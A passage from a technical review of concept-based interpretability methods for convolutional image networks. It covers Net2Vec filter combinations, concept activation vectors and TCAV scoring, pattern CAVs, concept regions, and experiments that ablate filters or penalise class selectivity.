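Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each filter was best for. About 15% of the filters in conv1 were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation or 30 in classification. Some sharing was inevitable, since there were 10.7 concepts per conv1 filter in segmentation and 18.6 in classification. But the sharing was uneven, and in nearly every layer a substantial number of filters were never the best choice for any concept.

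Some shared filters respond to related things. Filter 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. It may well have a single meaning, such as "body of a grazing animal", for which Broden has no label. Similarly, when Agrawal and colleagues compared the 50 most useful conv5 filters for each of their classes, they found that related classes were more likely to share filters, although different classes mostly relied on different ones.

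Single filters can also miss a concept entirely in some images. The IoU used so far can hide this because it pools the pixels of all images before dividing. Suppose two images each contain 100 dog pixels, and a filter marks 50 of them in one image and nothing else in either. The pooled IoU is 50/200 = 0.25, even though the filter missed one dog entirely. When Fong and Vedaldi computed IoU image by image, the best single filters for "dog" and "train" scored zero on many images, often because no activation passed the threshold. They then sorted the remaining images by score and looked at examples across the range. For "dog" and "airplane", the combination's masks were informative for most examples, even those with low scores, while the single filter's masks made sense only for examples with higher scores.

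This is a good reason to distrust pictures of a filter's strongest responses, but the filter may still have responded weakly to the other dogs. In the AlexNet that Agrawal and colleagues examined, about 28% of conv5 activations were above zero, and a threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% discards almost all of them. The weaker responses can still be useful. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation with 1, which keeps the weak responses but discards differences in strength, the conv5 score on an image classification task fell only from 65.6 to 60.8.

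### Concepts as vectors

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi correlated the filters' individual IoU scores with their learned weights in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. The correlation was statistically significant for 47% of concepts in conv1 and 82% in conv5. Filters that do well alone therefore tend to get larger weights, which makes Network Dissection's labels a partial guide to the combination. It is less clear how good a guide they are, because with 256 filters a correlation of only about 0.16 passes the paper's significance test.

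Net2Vec also compares whole vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the same layer of the same network, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) for segmentation, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) for classification. The tasks probably explain the difference. Few of the training images for dog segmentation contain cats, so training does little to make the vector exclude them. In classification, training does little to separate dogs from muzzles, because most pictures with a dog also show its muzzle.

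Adding and subtracting vectors gave some sensible results. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky" (similarity 0.17), "grass" minus "green" to "earth" (0.22), and "tree" minus "wood" to "plant" (0.36). These similarities are low. Among 682 random vectors in 256 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector would score nearly 0.2 by chance, so the evidence for "sky" is that it ranked first, not its score. A few chosen examples also can't show how often the arithmetic works.

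More systematic evidence has since come from networks that process both images and text. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape in three such models. Two vectors were more similar if their objects shared a colour or a shape, and it mattered little which colour or shape they shared. We would expect this pattern if the models encode colour and shape independently and add them together.

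### Why a better prediction doesn't settle how a concept is stored

Net2Vec shows that a weighted combination of filters usually predicts a concept better than one filter does. A combination can do this even if the network doesn't store the concept in that combination. For example, suppose filter A's activation is h + g and filter B's is g, where h is 1 if there is a horse and 0 if there isn't, and g is the amount of grass, between 0 and 2. Filter A alone is unreliable, because a lot of grass without a horse gives a higher activation than a horse without grass. Filter B alone carries no information about horses unless horses and grass tend to appear together. But A − B equals h, so weights of 1 and −1 detect the horse perfectly.

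Suppose filter A responds to horses and grass, and filter B responds only to grass. The best combination for detecting horses weights both filters equally in absolute terms, because filter B cancels the grass signal in filter A. A ranking by absolute weight would therefore list both as important, even though adding a horse to the picture changes only filter A. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) builds this distinction into a general model, in which the activations at a position are a sum of concept signals, distractors and a constant. In this model, the direction along which a concept changes the activations can differ from the direction that best detects it. Net2Vec learns the direction that best detects the concept, so its combinations can include more filters than the concept actually changes.

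A probe may also detect a concept that the network itself has done little to extract. Schwalbe and colleagues point out that a network that passed its input through unchanged would still contain all the information about a concept, since people can find the concept in the picture. A powerful enough probe could find it there too. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum guards against this, because it can then use only information that the network has already made easy to extract. The probe can still rely on clues that are merely correlated with the concept.

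Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be using only such clues. They trained linear probes for 148 Broden object concepts on a late layer of a ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without for each probe. For each concept, they then trained a second probe to separate images the first had wrongly labelled as containing the concept from other images, so the second probe was trained without any real examples of the concept. The second horse probe, for instance, had to rely on whatever features had led the first to label horse-free images as horses. On test images, the first probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

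These probes had a separate weight for every filter at every position, so they could pick up accidental patterns more easily than Net2Vec, which has a single weight per filter. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that probes trained on object masks, as in Net2Vec segmentation, responded less to backgrounds. For "car", they responded most to shiny metal, while ordinary probes also responded to roads and vegetation.

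Masks do not fully remove the problem. Schwalbe and colleagues cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and tested Net2Vec segmentation in seven networks, some of them convolutional. Compared with arbitrary backgrounds, average IoU for boats was 14% higher on water scenes. For cats it was 8% higher indoors, and for sheep it was 7% higher in fields and 7% lower indoors. Other results, such as a gain for boats on open land, were harder to explain. Training the weights on randomised backgrounds reduced some of the bias, which suggests that part of it came from the example images. Any remaining bias may come from the network itself.

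### Whether one vector per concept is enough

Net2Vec assigns each concept a single vector, which works best if the network treats all examples of a concept, such as cars, similarly. Mikriukov and colleagues tested this assumption by learning a separate vector for each image. This vector, called a *local concept embedding*, contains the filter weights that best separate the concept from its background in that image. They computed 3,212 of these for 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with object masks, and grouped similar vectors into clusters.

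In two networks trained to locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars. Networks trained only to classify images had no cluster for distant cars, perhaps because their training pictures mostly show objects close up. The vectors for "truck" overlapped with those for cars and buses, partly because of labelling errors and partly because "truck" covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries.

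Mikriukov and colleagues also compared the older methods on newer networks. The table gives the average IoU in a late layer of each of the three convolutional networks they tested. "Cluster vector" is the average of the local vectors in the best-matching cluster.

| Network | Single filter | 16 filters | All filters (Net2Vec) | Cluster vector | Local vector, own image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
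| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Full combinations scored more than twice as high as single filters in all three networks, so the advantage that Fong and Vedaldi found extends beyond AlexNet and its contemporaries. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it counts a single filter as active wherever its activation is above zero, a much looser rule than Network Dissection's top 0.5%. The 16-filter version keeps the largest Net2Vec weights and sets the rest to zero without learning new ones, so it does not fairly test the earlier finding that 16 filters suffice for objects.

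The case for several vectors per concept is weaker. Local vectors score well partly because each is tested on the image that produced it. Cluster vectors beat Net2Vec by only 0.01 to 0.05, even though their score comes from the best match among several. The clusters may also reflect an object's surroundings as much as the concept, since each local vector separates the object from one particular background. For example, the vectors for people grouped partly by activity, such as tennis, skiing or surfing.

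Research on language models has moved further away from single vectors. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from such models, lists proposals that represent concepts as curved surfaces or as regions enclosed by a set of points. It focuses on affine subspaces, which are flat like a line or a plane but can have more dimensions and need not pass through the origin. A concept such as "car" might occupy a plane, with one direction in the plane corresponding to the car's distance. For the three convolutional networks in the table, cluster vectors give only small gains, which suggests that a single vector already captures most of what a linear method can recover about everyday objects.

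## The case for directions defined by examples: concept activation vectors

Network Dissection and Net2Vec can only test concepts that have already been labelled in a large set of pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted a method that people with little knowledge of machine learning could apply to any concept, without retraining or altering the network. In their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), users define a concept by supplying examples of it. For example, to test whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things, and TCAV computes a direction for "striped" from them.

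Concept activation vectors can work even if no single filter has a meaning of its own. Kim and colleagues treat a layer's activations as a space whose axes may mean nothing to a person, and human concepts as belonging to a different space. They interpret the network by translating between the two, and they expect a linear translation to be useful. They accept that it will miss some of what the network does and will never cover every concept a person might have.

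### From example pictures to a score

To test whether "striped" matters for "zebra", the procedure is:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and flatten each picture's block of activations into one long list.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of lists apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
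5. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the network's zebra output changes as the activations move along the CAV.
6. Compute the share of zebra pictures for which this rate of change is positive. This is the TCAV score.
7. Repeat the procedure with many different sets of random pictures, typically 500, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to training a linear probe, and the CAV is the probe's weights, rescaled. The new part is step 5, which computes a directional derivative that Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

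S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for picture x, v is the CAV, and h is the part of the network that computes the raw "zebra" score from a. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast that score changes as each activation rises. A positive S means a small step from a towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for this picture.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For three zebra pictures:

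| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The score depends only on their signs. If the second gradient were (10, −10), its sensitivity would be −2 and the average would drop from 0.33 to −0.27, but the score would still be 2/3. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" might have the same score for "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

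Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take magnitude into account. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with a value from a smooth curve, which is close to one half when the sensitivity is near zero and approaches 0 or 1 as the sensitivity becomes more negative or more positive. With the curve's steepness set to 1, the three pictures above contribute 0.66, 0.42 and 0.79, for a score of 0.62. Because the curve levels off, this version still barely distinguishes a large sensitivity from a very large one.

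The derivative lets TCAV test whether the network uses a concept, which a probe's accuracy can't show. In the earlier example with filters A and B, the concept lies along A + B, but the next layer computes only A − B. The gradient is (1, −1), so the sensitivity along A + B is zero. The TCAV score is misleading here because it counts only positive sensitivities. It is therefore 0, which a reader would normally take as a strong negative influence. A derivative also describes only the effect of a small change, not what the network would do if someone removed the stripes altogether, so it is weaker evidence than a causal intervention that removes them.

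TCAV scores don't show whether concepts line up with filters. Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change the scores, just as it doesn't change a probe's accuracy, because the CAV and the gradient rotate together. A high TCAV score for stripes could therefore come from a single stripe filter, in which case the CAV could lie along that filter's axis, or equally from a combination of hundreds of filters.

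### Testing a score against chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues needed a way to reject meaningless ones. They compared the average score with 0.5 because a random direction is as likely to have a positive sensitivity as a negative one. A single meaningless direction can still score close to 0 or 1. This happens when the gradient is nearly the same for every zebra picture, because almost all the sensitivities along any one direction then have the same sign.

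In some common networks, such as ResNet-50, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last convolutional block. The gradient of a class's raw score at the output of that block is therefore the same for every picture, so every CAV scores exactly 0 or 1, unless its sensitivity is zero. A perfect score from one CAV means little at this layer, and the evidence has to come from the repeated runs.

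Kim and colleagues apply a two-sided t-test to the scores from these runs, with a Bonferroni correction, which here halves the p-value threshold for significance. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but did not pass the test. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use a variation that compares the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures, instead of assuming that the chance score is 0.5.

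Even a small effect can pass the test. Suppose 500 runs give scores with an average of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so the average lies more than three standard errors above 0.5 and passes. The runs also differ only in their random pictures. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) shows that this alone can make scores differ considerably from run to run. Averaging helps with this variation, but it can't correct a flaw in the concept pictures, which affects all 500 runs in the same way.

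### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train a *relative CAV*, using examples of other concepts instead of random pictures as the comparison set. For "striped", this set might contain dotted and meshed textures. The resulting direction points from those textures towards stripes, so it leaves out much of what all textures have in common.

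A high relative score for stripes against dots can mean that stripes raise the network's output for a class more than dots do, or only that they lower it less. Suppose that researchers find a concept's direction by subtracting the average activations of one set of examples from those of the other. Before rescaling, the relative sensitivity is then the plain sensitivity for stripes minus the plain sensitivity for dots. If these are −0.1 and −0.5, the relative sensitivity is +0.4, even though both textures lower the output.

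Even for an ordinary CAV, the comparison set partly determines what the direction means. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for features that doctors look for in skin lesions. With random comparison images, accuracy was only 50–65%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they used images in which experts had marked the feature as absent. CAVs for simple artefacts, such as dark corners or a ruler, reached 80–90%.

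Many of Kim and colleagues' results, including those for zebras, come from relative CAVs. In GoogLeNet and Inception v3, they found high scores for "red" in fire engines, "striped" in zebras and "Siberian husky" in dogsleds. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had been trained to predict gender. Using just 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which pictures generated to activate a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the weight.

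They checked some CAVs by sorting new pictures according to how closely their activations matched the CAV's direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The CAV had evidently captured the clothing in photographs of chief executives, which may not be what a user intended.

### Experiments with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how much GoogLeNet relies on stripes, so agreement with common sense is weak support for TCAV. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They wrote a caption into each picture of a cab, cucumber or zebra, and made a different training set for each network. In one set, the caption always named the object. In the other three, each caption had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit", and this probability differed between sets.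 They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. The more a network relied on the captions, the worse it should do on this test.

For each class, they trained one CAV on the pictures and another on captions with all the other pixels shuffled. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the image, and the image concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the image rose along with the accuracy. The scores followed the estimated truth, but the test covered only four networks with two competing clues.

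De Santis and colleagues ran a similar test with the same three classes and got a less favourable result. They added a letter in a coloured square, such as a "T" for taxis, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, and tested the networks on pictures with the wrong letter. TCAV did well on the network trained without letters. In the others, accuracy fell as the networks came to rely on the letters, but the TCAV scores stayed high for both the objects and the letters. When two clues both raise the class output, the signs can't show which raises it more. The networks ended with a step that averages each channel over its positions. If only a linear layer followed this step, the gradients at the last convolutional layer would have been the same for every picture, making intermediate scores impossible for any single CAV. De Santis and colleagues' own measure includes magnitude and tracked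 the changes in accuracy much better.

Kim and colleagues also used their captioned pictures to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them maps from two of the four networks, made with two different methods. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

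This is good evidence against using these maps to compare two concepts. It is less direct evidence for TCAV, because the raters never saw TCAV results. People can easily see which of two scores is higher, so the usefulness of TCAV depends almost entirely on whether the scores are right.

The last test involved a medical network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on a scale from 0 to 4. Kim and colleagues defined concepts from the signs that doctors look for. At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the relevant signs and a low score to an irrelevant one. At level 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. This fitted a known error, because the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The medical expert they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues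 didn't test whether this would correct the error, so the case shows how TCAV can suggest an explanation but doesn't confirm that explanation.

### A weight for every filter at every position

Flattening turns a layer of width w and height h with c channels into a list of w × h × c numbers, and the CAV has a separate weight for each. Net2Vec needs only one weight per filter. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, Net2Vec would need 2,048 weights, while a CAV has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352.

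Overfitting is therefore a serious risk, especially as the example sets are small. For example, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) used 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones per CAV in *FastCAV*. Only accuracy on new pictures shows that the direction is related to the concept. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. Classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people were more accurate in later layers.

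A flattened CAV can also encode where a concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues showed this by folding the list back into its original block and measuring the length of the weight vector at each position. They used artificial pictures of several shapes whose colour, texture and position they controlled. When red shapes appeared anywhere in the examples, the lengths were about equal across the grid, at least when averaged over several CAVs. When red shapes appeared only on the left, the weights were large on the left and close to zero on the right. The weights also reflected where the stripes were in photographs of striped textures after they greyed out either the middle or the edges.

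The difference affects TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with a class called "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores for this class, but those for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. This helps when the concept includes a location, such as "there is a wall to the left". But if users only want "striped" and their examples happen to have stripes in one part of the picture, they will get a narrower concept than they intended. Plotting the lengths of the weights reveals the problem.

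Pooling avoids this by discarding position information. De Santis and colleagues average the finished CAV over all positions, which leaves one weight per filter, as in Net2Vec. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes pooling each channel by average or maximum before computing the CAV. Pooling can also destroy a concept. For example, a filter's weights average to zero if they are +1 on the left half and −1 on the right half.

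### Subtracting averages instead of training a classifier

Kim and colleagues' software trains a support vector machine (SVM) by default. This is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A simpler option is the difference of means:

v = (average of the concept activations) − (average of the random activations)

De Santis and colleagues used this method and credited it to Martin and Weller (2019), who found that it gave more consistent directions than SVMs or logistic classifiers. Mini and colleagues steered their maze-solving network with vectors they built by a similar subtraction.

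Schmalwasser and colleagues designed FastCAV to save time, and it was on average 46 times faster than the SVM. It subtracts the average activation for all the pictures, concept and random together, from the average for the concept pictures. With n₁ random and n₂ concept pictures, the result is n₁/(n₁ + n₂) times the difference of means, so the two vectors are identical after scaling to length 1. The researchers also show that FastCAV's vector matches the SVM's when both groups of activations have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with equal spread in every direction and the SVM's boundary depends on nearly all the examples. They concede that these assumptions are strong, but report that FastCAV and the SVM give similar results in practice.

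Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrived at the same vector for a different reason. They argue that a classifier's weights are the wrong thing to use as a concept's direction, because training also adjusts them to cancel unrelated signals. Their *pattern CAV* instead measures how each activation varies with the concept label t:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

When the label is simply "present" or "absent", this reduces to the difference of means.

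The earlier example of horses and grass shows why the choice matters. Filter A responds to both and filter B only to grass, so the best classifier weights are (1, −1). If grass is equally common with and without horses, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is how adding a horse changes the activations. Suppose the network's "meadow" output depends only on filter B, so its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity along the classifier's direction is −1 before rescaling, which suggests that horses count against "meadow". The sensitivity along the pattern CAV is 0, which is correct because adding a horse doesn't change filter B.

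The pattern CAV loses this advantage if the unrelated signal tends to occur with the concept. If the average amount of grass is 1.5 in pictures with horses and 0.5 in the others, the difference of means becomes (2, 1), and "meadow" appears to depend on horses. The classifier's weights would still detect horses perfectly in this case.

Pahde and colleagues compared the methods on artificial pictures of birds in ten classes. A single part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class, and the other parts were random, so the networks had to use the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance, and CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier fell short. In ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum. We can probably learn little about the CAVs from that tie, because ResNet-18 also has only averaging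 and a linear layer after its last block, so any direction there would score 0 or 1.

In their other, more informative comparison, Pahde and colleagues created pairs of pictures with and without a concept, such as a printed timestamp, and treated the resulting change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, pattern CAVs were closer to this direction than SVM weights were, but the SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. They therefore recommend pattern CAVs for measuring or changing a network's response to a concept, and say that classifiers may be better for detecting the concept.

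### Concepts that are quantities or regions

Some concepts vary continuously rather than being simply present or absent. Pathologists who grade breast cancer, for example, look at the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the linear classifier with a linear regression that predicts a measurement, such as the average area of the nuclei, from the flattened activations. The regression weights give the direction in which the measurement increases.

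They also propose a score to replace the share of positive signs:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, so a poor fit pulls the score towards zero. Dividing all the scores by the largest absolute value then puts them between −1 and 1. In a ResNet-101 trained to recognise tumour tissue, a texture measure called contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Another, called correlation, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so higher values moved the output strongly towards "no tumour". Br uses the sizes of the sensitivities, but multiplying them all by ten would also multiply their mean and standard deviation by ten, leaving Br unchanged. Br therefore measures how consistent a concept's effect is, relative to its average, more than how large it is.

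In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) question whether a concept needs to have a direction. Training encourages a classifier to separate its classes, but doesn't require it to separate "striped" from "not striped" with a flat boundary. For example, suppose a layer with two activations places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but not the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means gives no direction, because both groups average (0, 0).

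Their alternative is a concept activation region, the part of the activation space where a concept is mostly present. They find it with a kernel classifier, which compares a new picture's activations with those of the examples and can draw curved boundaries. In their experiments, this located concepts more accurately than a flat boundary did. But as with any more powerful probe, its success is weaker evidence that the network itself has extracted the concept.

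A region has no single direction to differentiate along, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region. They found that these scores agreed better with human annotations of the pictures than TCAV scores did. Any accurate detector of stripes would also agree with the annotations, because most pictures of zebras contain stripes. But the new score doesn't depend on the network's output, so zebras could score close to 1 for "striped" even if the network's zebra output ignored stripes.

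## Whether single filters are the units the network computes with

A label such as "bed" describes what activates a filter, but it doesn't show that the network needs the filter to recognise bedrooms. Researchers can test this directly by ablation, which means removing the filter from the trained network and measuring how much worse the network performs. Those who tried this in 2018 disagreed about what the results showed. A second dispute is about polysemantic filters, which respond to several unrelated concepts and so don't fit the idea that each filter detects one thing.

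### Removing filters one at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether filters that respond mainly to one class matter more than other filters. They measured this preference with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

They averaged a filter's activation over all positions and all test images of each class. The highest of these class averages is μ₁, and the average over all the other classes is μ₂. A filter that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if a filter responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

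They then set each filter's whole channel to zero, one filter at a time, and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. They did this in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also tested a small non-convolutional network trained to classify handwritten digits.

Removing the most selective filters did not do the most damage, which suggests that the networks did not rely mainly on them. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. In the ResNet-50, removing highly selective filters was no more harmful than removing others.

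The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and the later layers showed no relationship. Part of the overall correlation may reflect depth, since filters in deeper layers are more selective and removing one does less damage. An early edge filter helps with every class, so it can be important without being selective.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective filters may even harm a network, and that studying networks through such filters "may be misleading". They acknowledged, however, that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for concepts in general. A filter can have low class selectivity and still detect a broader concept. For example, six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, and a filter that averages 1 for each of these and 0 for each of the four vehicle classes would be a perfect animal detector with a class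 selectivity of only 0.29.

### Which classes suffer

Some of the researchers behind Network Dissection replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed single filters from AlexNets and ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet or Places365 and recorded the change in accuracy for each class as well as the change in average accuracy.

One conv5 filter in the Places365 AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the net loss. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 filters, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class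 by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Even if a filter were the only thing that let a network recognise one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, removing it would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points on average. This explains the ResNet-50 result well but the CIFAR-10 result less well, because losing one class out of ten could lower accuracy by up to 10 points.

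The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes, each with only 200 test images, will also look fairly large by chance. To control for this, the researchers rotated the layer at random, removed one of the new directions, and rotated back. Removing a filter did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did. Like Network Dissection's rotation experiment, this test did not try well-chosen combinations of filters.

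They also tried to predict which class would be hurt most by removing a filter. They trained five AlexNets from different starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the filters of three, and tested it on the filters of the other two. Using only how well each filter matched the Broden concepts, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of filters. Class selectivity did about as well, at 38.1%. A filter's label therefore helps predict its role, although the prediction was wrong for most filters.

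The two groups agree on much of the evidence. The reply confirms that selective filters matter less for overall accuracy, but adds that they matter more for their worst-affected class. It calls this second relationship particularly strong. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) call it relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude, which would explain only about 5% of the variation in rank. They accept that some highly selective filters are critical for individual classes, but point out that many others are unimportant.

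### What removing one filter can miss

Suppose three filters all respond to beds with an activation of 1, and the network answers "bedroom" if their sum is at least 2. Removing any one filter leaves a sum of 2, so the answer doesn't change, and a researcher who removes filters one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. But if two are removed, the sum falls to 1 and the network no longer answers "bedroom".

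Removing filters in groups reveals some of this redundancy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, the researchers took one class at a time and repeatedly removed the conv5 filter whose removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random filters made almost no difference. Each class therefore seems to depend on a small group of filters, much as Agrawal and colleagues had found.

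Training can also change how redundant the filters are. The same researchers trained an AlexNet with dropout on conv5, which switches off a random half of the channels at each training step, so the network could no longer rely on any one filter in that layer. Removing a single conv5 filter then did far less damage to the class it affected most, and Network Dissection labelled many fewer filters. Overall accuracy was only 2 points lower. The information about each class was evidently still in the layer, but spread over more filters.

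A large effect can mislead too. In the earlier example of horses and grass, a network could detect horses by computing A − B, where filter B responds only to grass. Removing B would make the network detect horses in empty fields, even though B doesn't respond to horses.

The measured importance of a filter also depends partly on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues compared setting each channel to zero with setting it to its average activation. Using the average did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, so they used zero in their main experiments.

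### Training networks to have fewer selective filters

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a filter that was present throughout training. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective filters in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

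The average runs over the filters in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. They trained 20 networks from different starting points for each setting. Penalising selectivity had these effects:

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | cut by a factor of 1.6 | up 2 points |
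| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | cut by a factor of 3 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 20 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 5 | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | cut by a factor of 10 | down about 1 point |

In the first row, accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, and the largest cut it to about 25%. The results were similar when the researchers applied the reward or penalty to just the last three layers, which suggests that the drop didn't happen only because early layers need general-purpose filters.

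The penalty might only move a network's class preferences from single filters to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted combinations of filters. In all but the last two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the preferences had not simply moved. In those two layers, the combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty, so some of the selectivity there may have moved from single filters to combinations.

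The index also changes when a constant is added to a filter's activation, even though the filter separates the classes equally well. If a filter averages 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, its selectivity is 1. Adding 10 to its activation changes the averages to 11 and 10 and the selectivity to 1/21, or about 0.05. A network could lower its score in this way and still have a filter that separates cats from everything else. This probably doesn't fully explain the penalised networks' lower scores, because Leavitt and Morcos also compared layers using a measure that ignores added constants and rotations. They found that the layers of penalised networks differed more from those of ordinary networks than from those of other penalised networks.

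These experiments are good evidence that a convolutional network can classify images well with much less class selectivity than it normally learns. But an ordinary network may still use its selective filters. The AlexNet with the bed filter relied on it to recognise youth hostels, even if another AlexNet could have learned to recognise them without one. Understanding a particular trained network requires knowing what it uses, and ablation is the more relevant test of that, despite its flaws.

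### Filters that respond to unrelated things

Unlike the disputed filters discussed so far, some filters have no clear preference. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe a filter, number 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The network's linear last layer couldn't tell a clock from a cauliflower using this filter alone, so it has to combine the filter with others.

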